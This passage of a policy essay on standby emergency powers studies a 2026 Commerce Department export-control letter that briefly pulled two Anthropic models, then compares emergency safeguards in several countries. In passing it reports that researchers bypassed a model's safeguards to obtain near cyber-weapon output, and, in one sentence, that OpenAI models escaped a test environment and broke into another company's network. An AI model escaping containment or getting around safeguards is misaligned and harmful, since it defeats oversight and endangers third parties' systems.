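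The threat cited in these emergencies was the lapse of export controls. In June 1994 President Clinton told Congress that without controls foreign buyers would have unrestricted access to American technology, "posing an unusual and extraordinary threat". That phrase comes from the economic emergency law's condition for using its powers. Congress extended the export statute a few days later, but it expired again in August and the president declared a second emergency. Clinton (1994), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said the two branches had not "permitted export controls to lapse" since 1949.

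Congress could have prevented each lapse with an ordinary vote, so the lapses were hardly a sudden danger. It also tolerated the arrangement for more than two decades, which suggests that most members wanted the controls to continue. But a sunset clause has little effect when another standby power authorizes the same controls, and a president who can keep them in place with a signature has less reason to bargain with Congress over renewal.

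### Wider rules for chips and a new power over technology

In 2018 Congress ended the reliance on emergencies by passing the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. Since then, the Commerce Department has made some of its biggest changes by widening the foreign direct product rule, a Cold War rule that extends American controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In 2020 the department widened it to stop foreign factories from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and in October 2022 it widened the rule again to keep advanced chips from China. Neither change needed a vote in Congress. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), the 2022 controls attracted little media attention because mainly specialists were following AI policy at the time.

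The 2018 Act also created a power that the department used much less. Several departments, led by Commerce, were to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and Commerce was to control their export. Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the law would close gaps that could let technology such as AI reach China. The department listed AI among 14 fields it might control.

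The Congressional Research Service found that by June 2021 the department had used this process for only a few narrow items, such as software for analysing geospatial images. It had added some other items after agreeing on them with allies. Industry groups had asked for narrow controls, but some members of Congress complained that the work was too slow.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control AI models more directly, with a rule on exports of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

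The department can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs an export licence for a particular item or customer. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule. According to Just Security, the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it publishes a broader restriction. The department can use this standby power without a declaration, a vote or a public announcement.

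### From release to recall and back

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in April 2026 that it would give only a small group of partners access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. Officials soon became worried about one of the companies with access, a South Korean telecommunications firm. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials then considered export controls but held off after Anthropic ended the firm's access.

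On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two new models.

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and ran on the same underlying model, but had extra safeguards against dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

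At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States unless they were permanent residents. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions were to apply until the Commerce Department revised or withdrew them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

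Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whose access the letter did not restrict.

Anthropic executives then negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick let trusted partners on a list use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests.

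### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter of 12 June four days after Anthropic received it. Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22, an export regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

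The regulation is poorly suited to an order that covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but reports no known precedent for applying this rule to people of every nationality. A ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian customer. The government could defend the order on that ground, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence for almost any online service that a spy might want to use.

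The 2018 provision fits the subject better because its sponsors had AI in mind, but it poses a procedural problem. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that Congress wanted several agencies to identify emerging technologies through a regular process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that the order had not gone through such a review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that "is informed" letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

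### Whether using a model is an export

Even if both provisions apply to AI models, they only let the department control exports. The argument that Anthropic was exporting nothing when it let foreigners use Fable 5 has four steps:

1. A company exports an item by sending it abroad. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States.
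2. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a request and receives an answer. The model's weights and code stay on servers that the user cannot see into.
3. The department has long treated such services as outside export law. It issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release.
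4. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that members thought the department did not already have that power.

The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

The department could reply that heavy use of a model can transfer some of the technology. In a process called distillation, a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the analogy to a technology transfer weak. With much effort, engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

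Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks that the order had a plausible legal framework but that its strength depends on exactly what the government was controlling. The table lists the possibilities.

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Foreigners affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, since the weights are the technology itself | Anthropic staff who handle them |
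| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Users who seek such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, given the earlier opinions | All users |

Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, the broadest of the three. Rozenshtein argues that to defend that breadth, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

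Another possible objection concerns free speech. The economic emergency law bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review, the export regulations lack this limit, though they have a similar exception for widely published software. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2018 Act applies the limit to controls on emerging technologies. Lutnick cited that part of the Act. No court has decided whether an AI model's answers are informational materials.

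The order probably exceeded the department's powers insofar as it applied to ordinary users. An agency may change its reading of a law, but Lutnick did not explain why the department was abandoning a position it had held since 2009. The restriction on foreign employees who worked directly with the weights had a stronger legal basis.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

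Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as narrow. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had identified a few minor, known security flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including older and cheaper ones of its own, and reported that all could reproduce the most serious result. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

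Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it made claims that others could check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The government gave outsiders much less to examine. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be accurate, since strong safeguards may still have a serious gap.

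Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a disagreement that better evidence would not settle. Anthropic assumed that the government should restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. Officials may have thought that a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models share it. Hoefer gives a good reason for the second view. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But by the same reasoning, the government should also restrict the other models with that ability, and officials reportedly had no plans to do so.

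Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company. If the report is true, the military-intelligence rule makes much more sense.

### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

The choice of company also raised suspicion. Over the winter, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Procurement law defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, a poor fit for an American supplier that disagrees with its customer over terms of use.

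Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that Anthropic and the government were fighting separate cases over the designation in federal courts in Washington and California when the export order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

His remark shows hostility in one department, but Lutnick signed the order in another. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if the aim was to punish Anthropic. Still, officials who dislike a company may judge its risks more harshly than a rival's, and this bias is hard to detect when the order is a private letter without stated reasons.

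### Congress and the lawsuit

Two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter of 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act.

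Five Democrats called the power "infrequently used" and the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, and noted that OpenAI's models had since escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. But they wanted published standards, a way for companies to appeal, and a statute. They also worried that customers who could lose an American model overnight would turn to Chinese ones. They wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order, though this is weak evidence of what customers will do.

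Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but complied, and never challenged it in court. It had recently filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and did sue. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

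As a result, no court ruled on the order. In Canada, judges reviewed the 2022 emergency years after it ended, using evidence from a compulsory inquiry. The 2018 Act requires no such inquiry after an "is informed" letter, so the main legal questions remain open for the next letter.

### Influence without a formal order

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company did this at the government's request. OpenAI called the limit short-term and released the model to the public in July. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024, and says OpenAI complied under protest.

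OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had already shown the model to officials. But it agreed two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, when refusing would have looked riskier than it had in May.

A congressman later asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the scheme in the June executive order, and that the industry now knew this. The order did not create a compulsory licence, but export controls gave officials a way to penalise companies that stayed out of the voluntary scheme.

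Anthropic's settlement raises a similar concern. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The company also promised officials earlier access to future models and significant computing power for government research. It had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and may have wanted to offer much of this anyway. But none of these promises concerns the sale of a particular model to a particular foreigner, and Anthropic made them while it needed the government's permission to serve its customers.

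A standby power can change what companies do before anyone activates it, and a count of formal orders leaves out those effects. In this period, the count would include one order but not the limited release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's earlier decision to cut off the South Korean firm may be another omitted effect, if the company knew that officials were considering controls.

### Premature use, mission creep or substitution

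Substitution best describes the June order. The government wanted a company to fix or withdraw a product it considered unsafe, and no statute gave the government that power. Lutnick's statement when he lifted the controls supports this reading, because he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is how a regulator describes a product review. Just Security warned at the time that, without broader AI safety rules, the department might have no option but private orders like this one.

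However, the administration had partly created the gap in the law itself, by abandoning the rule on model weights and making its June scheme voluntary. Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of sending a private letter, the department could have published a technical definition of the models that concerned it, using a temporary category in the export regulations. It had done this for the geospatial software in 2020. A published control would not have settled whether using a model is an export, but it would have applied to every company with a similar model.

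In the invented example of 100 crises, the order belongs among the nine interventions in which a government without a fitting power stretches an old law, and it supports the claim that governments act anyway. It does not show that a dedicated AI law would have prevented it, since President Trump used an emergency law for his tariffs when better-fitting trade laws were available. It also does not show what the government would have done with no usable law. According to Sacks, Anthropic had already refused a request, so without such a law Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while the company worked on a fix.

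Whether the order was also mission creep depends on the provision. Congress expected the emerging-technology power to cover AI, so using it on an AI model was close to its original purpose. But the military-intelligence rule is meant to keep American technology from the spy agencies of a few rival states, and Lutnick used it to stop a Canadian employee of a legal software company from using Fable 5. Evidence that one of those agencies was trying to get the models would weaken the case for calling this mission creep, though it would not explain why the order had to cover every nationality.

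The order also looks premature on the public evidence. Lutnick never identified a military-intelligence use, and other models could apparently do the same things, yet officials took no action against them. The quick settlement is weak evidence either way, because it may mean that a serious danger had a simple remedy or that the danger was small from the start.

This part of the judgement is the easiest to overturn, because it relies heavily on Anthropic's tests and the government's silence. If the Commerce Department published an evaluation showing that Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get from other models, the order would look like a reasonable, though still legally doubtful, response to an urgent problem. Records of the conversations before 12 June would also matter, because they could show whether the company had several days to fix the problem and refused, or heard about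 it only a few hours before the letter.

Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler called the order a step toward objective standards for reviewing advanced models and expected public rules to follow. If the department publishes such rules and applies them to every developer, the June order will resemble the letters about chip sales that came before a general restriction. If it keeps sending private letters to one company at a time, that will strengthen the suspicion that officials prefer a power with few conditions to a law suited to the problem.

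## Which safeguards have limited use

The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter without a vote, and the letter stays in force until the department withdraws it. Legislators have put tighter limits on many other standby powers. The table compares the main powers described so far.

| Power | Longest time unused | Who activates it | Trigger | Time limit | Outside approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
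| Alien Enemies Act (US, 1798) | About 80 years | President | War, invasion or "predatory incursion" | None | None | 137 Venezuelans deported in 2025 |
| Section 338 tariffs (US, 1930) | 96 years | President | Discrimination against US business | None | None | 50% duties on Canadian goods |
| Section 265 entry bans (US, 1944) | 91 years | CDC | Serious danger of disease from abroad | None | None | Nearly 3 million expulsions; used again in 2026 |
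| Section 122 tariffs (US, 1974) | Over 50 years | President | Serious payments problem | 150 days | Congress, to extend | Ran for the full 150 days |
| Economic emergency law (US, 1977) | 2 years | President | Unusual threat from abroad | 1 year, renewable | None | Routine sanctions; tariffs struck down |
| Emergencies Act (Canada, 1988) | Almost 34 years | Cabinet | Emergency no other law can handle | 30 days for public disorder | Either house can end it | Used once; two courts ruled against it |
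| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (Britain, 2004) | At least 20 years | Ministers | Serious threat; other law inadequate | 30 days | Both houses, within 7 days | Not used for Covid-19 |
| Lone wolf provision (US, 2004) | At least 15 years | FBI | Foreigner engaged in terrorism | Power expired in 2020 | Secret court | No known use |
| Section 702 (US, 2008) | None | Intelligence agencies | Foreigner abroad with useful information | Yearly court approval | Secret court, for the programme | 349,823 targets in 2025 |
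| Shutdown rules (India, 2017) | None | Home secretary | Undefined emergency or public safety | 15 days per order | None | 65 shutdowns in 2025 |
| "Is informed" letter (US) | None | Commerce Department | Security risk | None | None | Two AI models restricted for 18 days |

The three powers that went unused longest have no time limit and need no outside approval, so neither safeguard can explain their disuse. India's shutdown rules and the American economic emergency law don't need outside approval either, and governments began using both within about two years.

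Time limits and outside approval seem to have more effect on how long each use lasts. Canada's emergency lasted nine days and the section 122 tariff lasted 150 days. The CDC's first border order lasted more than three years, and American national emergencies often last much longer. Some of this difference comes from the crises, since a pandemic lasts longer than a truck blockade.

A specific trigger requires officials to show that a particular condition has been met. This requirement may have kept the Trump administration from closing the border over mumps in 2019. Specific triggers did not stop Canada's ministers from invoking the Emergencies Act in 2022 or prevent deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, but they let others check the government's claims against the evidence. A narrow trigger can also exclude a real danger, as the FBI found when it wanted to search Zacarias Moussaoui's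 laptop in 2001.

### Sunsets

A sunset can end an order, the power behind it, or both. The section 122 tariff expired, but the president kept the power to impose such tariffs. When the power in section 702 expired, surveillance could continue under existing court orders. A drafter who wants the order and the power to end on the same day has to write that into the law.

A sunset on an order does little if the same official can issue another one, as with Manipur's internet shutdown and America's national emergencies.

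Sunset clauses have a better record than their critics suggest. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, found that most temporary laws passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had expired. These laws covered all kinds of subjects, so the finding may not hold for emergency powers, which governments have more reason to keep.

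Temporary laws also became more common, rising from 3.49 per cent of the laws passed by the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent of those passed by the nineteenth (2013 to 2015). *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports another sharp increase during the pandemic.

One reason may be that a sunset clause makes a bill easier to pass. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* reports that government bills with sunset clauses passed at a significantly higher rate than government bills in general. It also describes cases where the Israeli government used a sunset to overcome objections or avoid scrutiny. Governments may add sunsets mainly to urgent bills that would have passed anyway, so the clause may not cause the higher rate. If it does, sunsets lead legislators to create more powers, even though each one expires sooner.

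Supporters of sunsets also expect a renewal vote to make legislators review how a law has worked. Bar-Siman-Tov found a large gap between such theories and what the Knesset did. The US Congress renewed the lone wolf provision several times although the government had never used it. But its 2024 renewal of section 702 added new limits on FBI searches, because many members were willing to let the law lapse.

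Expiry can also do harm. If the critics of section 702 underestimate its value, the 2026 lapse will deprive intelligence agencies of information they cannot easily replace.

### Israel's emergency since 1948

Israel has been in a state of emergency since its foundation in 1948. Johnson explains in *Permanent Emergency* that the Knesset can declare and renew the emergency for a year at a time. While it lasts, the government can issue emergency regulations, which expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them. Formally, then, both the emergency and the regulations lapse without a parliamentary vote.

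The Knesset has kept renewing the emergency partly because Israel has faced war or the threat of it for most of that time, and partly because some other measures are valid only during a state of emergency. A member who thinks the emergency is unjustified may still vote to renew it to keep those measures in force. Legislators could avoid this problem by giving each measure its own legal basis, so that it would remain valid after the emergency ended.

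Johnson argues that constitutions cover how an emergency begins much more fully than how it ends. Germany's is a partial exception. It distinguishes four types of emergency and gives parliament a role in ending them, but Johnson gives no example of how those rules have worked in practice.

### France's two-year emergency

France passed its emergency law in 1955, during the Algerian war. The cabinet can declare an emergency by decree, but only parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. During an emergency, officials can place people under house arrest, ban demonstrations and order searches of homes by day or night.

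The government declared an emergency on 14 November 2015, after the terrorist attacks in and around Paris the previous evening. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted until 1 November 2017. Hennette-Vauchez (2018), in *La France sous état d'urgence*, reports that each extension passed quickly, often within 48 hours and after a single reading in each chamber. She describes the review of the terrorist threat as circular:

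1. The government told parliament that the threat remained high.
2. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, agreed on the basis of information from the government.
3. Many members of parliament relied on the Council's opinion instead of examining the threat themselves.

Parliament did narrow the emergency powers once, in May 2016, when it extended the emergency to cover the European football championship and the end of the Tour de France but removed the power to search homes. That extension was due to end on 26 July. On 14 July an attacker killed dozens of people in Nice, and a week later parliament extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power.

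In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, the deputy Didier Paris (2017) reported that officials had ordered about 4,500 searches by the end of June 2017, nearly half of them in the first 12 days. Prosecutors opened 30 cases of terrorist conspiracy as a result, or one for every 150 searches. Paris defends the early searches as a way to check suspicions and disrupt extremist networks. He also notes wide agreement that an emergency disrupts terrorist cells in its first days, but much less agreement about its value after that. This supports a short initial limit, because most of the searches took place before or soon after parliament first had to vote.

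The law's provision for ending an emergency automatically also gave parliament a reason to extend it. An emergency lapses 15 days after the government resigns, and French governments resign after national elections. With elections due in 2017, parliament passed the fifth extension partly to prevent a lapse.

The emergency formally ended when its last extension ran out, but a law of 30 October 2017 had already put four of its powers into ordinary law. Terra Nova (2018), a French think tank, lists them as closing places of worship, setting up security zones, restricting individuals' movements and searching premises. Parliament gave these powers their own expiry date, the end of 2020, but later extended them and made them permanent in 2021.

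Officials can use the new versions only against terrorism. Under the 1955 law, the Council of State had held, in a case brought by climate activists, that house arrest did not need a direct link to the danger behind the emergency. But the new versions of the four tools can be used without declaring an emergency or asking parliament for an extension. France's sunset ended the emergency, but demand for the measures remained, and a simple majority was enough to keep them.

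### South Korea in December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar emergency. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol became the first president to do so since 1979. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) and *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describe what followed.

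| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| By 11:25 p.m. | Crowds and lawmakers head for the National Assembly; police block the entrances, and some lawmakers climb the walls |
| About 11:25 p.m. | The army chief takes command and bans all political activity, including the assembly's |
| About midnight | More than 200 soldiers arrive by helicopter; over 150 lawmakers have reached the assembly, but many later arrivals struggle to reach the chamber |
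| 12:24 to 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter; staff hold them back with furniture and fire extinguishers |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| Next hour | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon says on television that he will accept the vote |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts martial law |

Accounts differ by a few minutes. The Korea Times (2024) puts the soldiers' entry at 12:24 a.m., about 20 minutes earlier than Won does.

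The vote bound Yoon because Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to comply when a majority of all assembly members demands an end to martial law (The Korea Times, 2025). The assembly has one chamber with 300 seats, so 151 votes were enough, and the president had no veto. The US Congress had a similar power over national emergencies until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983.

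The other safeguards failed that night. South Korea was not at war or facing serious unrest, and Yoon complained mainly that the opposition had impeached officials and cut his budget. The law also required him to consult the cabinet. According to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026), he called in 11 members, several of whom testified that he simply told them his decision. He left out nine others or told them too late.

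The vote succeeded partly because of circumstances that a drafter can't rely on. The main opposition party alone held a majority, with 171 seats, whereas British and French governments have usually controlled the chamber that votes on their emergencies. Lawmakers also managed to get into the building, and martial law would have continued if soldiers had kept the number inside below 151.

South Korea has since tried to fix the second weakness. BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025) reports a new law that bars soldiers and police from the assembly without the speaker's permission. A proposed constitutional amendment would have gone further by voiding martial law unless the assembly approved it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. Blocking the assembly would then end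 martial law instead of prolonging it. But in a real war, an attack that kept lawmakers from meeting would also end martial law.

The amendment failed in May 2026. It needed 191 votes, but only 178 lawmakers attended because Yoon's former party stayed away (Son, 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). On the second anniversary of the martial law declaration, President Lee Jae Myung again promised to revise the constitution (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv*).

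A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and he has appealed. He also received a final sentence of seven years for offences that included bypassing the cabinet. On 4 December an appeals court gave him 23 years over secret drone flights to the North Korean capital. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports the prosecutors' case that he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.

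If the prosecutors are right, this is the modern case that most closely matches Jackson's suspicion that emergency powers "kindle emergencies". It also shows a risk of strict triggers, because a leader who needs a military crisis to use a power has a reason to cause one.

### Making emergencies end unless legislators renew them

The US rule is the opposite of the failed Korean amendment. A national emergency continues unless Congress ends it, and the president can veto a resolution to do so. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, notes that Congress twice voted to end the border wall emergency but did not succeed. Congress has effectively ended only one emergency since 1976, and more than 40 remain in force.

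Members of both parties have introduced bills to reverse this rule, including the ARTICLE ONE Act and the REPUBLIC Act of 2023–24. Under these bills, a new emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal, including renewals of existing emergencies. The border wall emergency would have ended after 30 days under such a law, because neither chamber supported it.

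With more than 40 emergencies in force, most of them for sanctions, Congress might respond to the bills by approving all the renewals in one yearly vote, with few members studying them, much as the Knesset does with Israel's emergency. Diamond also expects President Trump to veto any bill that reduces his emergency powers.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), proposed a stricter version after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress met. Each later period would last two months and need more support than the one before:

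| Period | Votes needed in each chamber |
|---|---|
| First two months | More than 50% |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every later two months | 80% |

Under Ackerman's proposal, 21 of the 100 senators could end an emergency after six months, whereas overriding a veto now takes 67. Ackerman reasons that a simple majority is a weak test just after an attack, because nearly everyone will support emergency measures then. As the danger fades, the rising threshold gives more influence to the minority that is most likely to object.

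The proposal would also let a small minority end measures that most people still needed. Covid-19 lasted much longer than six months, and a fifth of either chamber could have demanded unrelated favours in exchange for each renewal.

A government could also avoid the rising threshold by using ordinary law. France's parliament needed only a simple majority to adopt the four tools in 2017, and under Ackerman's rules it would have had a reason to do so earlier. South Africa's constitution has a milder rising threshold, requiring a 60 per cent vote for any extension after the first. In 2020 its government responded to Covid-19 under a disaster law instead, which let ministers extend the state of disaster every month without a vote in parliament, and they did so for two years.

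Some governments may also ignore a difficult vote, which is one possible reading of Bjørnskov and colleagues' findings on second chambers.

### What courts can stop

American judges have become suspicious of governments that find sweeping new powers in old laws. Under the "major questions" doctrine, they require clear permission from Congress for powers of great economic or political importance, and they treat it as a warning sign when a government reads a long-standing law more broadly than anyone has before. Judges used the doctrine to strike down the eviction moratorium and President Biden's cancellation of student debt.

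The doctrine is less settled in emergencies than those cases suggest. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it in the tariff case, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*).

The major questions doctrine protects mainly against mission creep. It does little to prevent premature use, because a president can declare a doubtful emergency and then use a power that the law plainly grants. Section 338, for instance, explicitly mentions duties. The doctrine also has a drawback in a real crisis of a kind that Congress did not foresee. The only available law may be old and general, and a court that requires clear permission will stop the government from using it until Congress acts.

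Judges can stop premature use only if they examine whether an emergency exists, and they differ on whether they have the power to do that. Canadian judges examined this question in 2024 and 2026 because the law requires "reasonable grounds". South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that it could review the declaration of martial law even though it was a highly political decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. France's Council of State refused to end the emergency in January 2016 because the law gives the president wide discretion.

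Diamond wants American courts to take a "harder look" at emergency actions when a government has repeatedly misled them. Judges could hear witnesses, demand internal documents and ask whether the official reason is the real one. The Supreme Court did something similar in 2019, when it blocked a census question about citizenship because the government's stated reason was a pretext. Closer review would make doubtful declarations riskier for a president. It would also slow the response to real emergencies, and judges would have to decide which governments no longer deserved their trust.

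Even when courts rule against a government, they often do so late.

| Measure | Began | Main ruling against it | Still in force at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel seizure | April 1952 | June 1952 | Yes |
| Bulk phone records under section 215 | 2006 | May 2015 | Yes |
| US eviction moratorium | September 2020 | August 2021 | Yes |
| Canada's public order emergency | February 2022 | January 2024 | No |
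| South Korea's martial law | December 2024 | April 2025 | No |
| US emergency tariffs | February 2025 | February 2026 | Yes |

Emergency orders usually take effect at once, while a challenger has to find evidence, show personal harm and wait for a hearing. If the measure is secret, as the phone records programme was, nobody knows to sue. Judges may also leave a measure in place during an appeal, because stopping it could cause harm if the government wins. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that importers kept paying the emergency tariffs after a lower court ruled against them, until the Supreme Court agreed with that ruling.

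France's Constitutional Council also caused delay by often postponing the effect of its rulings. By January 2018, six of nine challenges to parts of the emergency law had succeeded. But when the Council found in June 2017 that the power to ban people from an area was unconstitutional, it left the power in force for another five weeks, and Parliament used the time to pass a corrected version.

A late ruling can still remedy some harms, such as tariffs the US government can refund, but not others, such as months in a foreign prison. Delay can also encourage officials to take a legal risk, as President Biden did with the last order halting evictions.

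A court may deter others more by punishing the people responsible than by cancelling their order. Future South Korean presidents will know that Yoon went to prison. But the threat of prison could make an official hesitate in a real crisis, a risk Gross accepts in his model, in which officials openly break the law and are judged afterwards.

### Exclusivity clauses

An exclusivity clause is meant to prevent substitution. Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case explains why it might work. He thought a president's power was strongest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest against its wishes. If a law states that it is the only way to take a measure, a president who takes it another way can't claim that Congress was silent.

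The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 contains the best-known example. Congress made that Act and the criminal wiretapping law the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance inside the United States. Congress also made such surveillance by officials a crime unless a statute authorised it.

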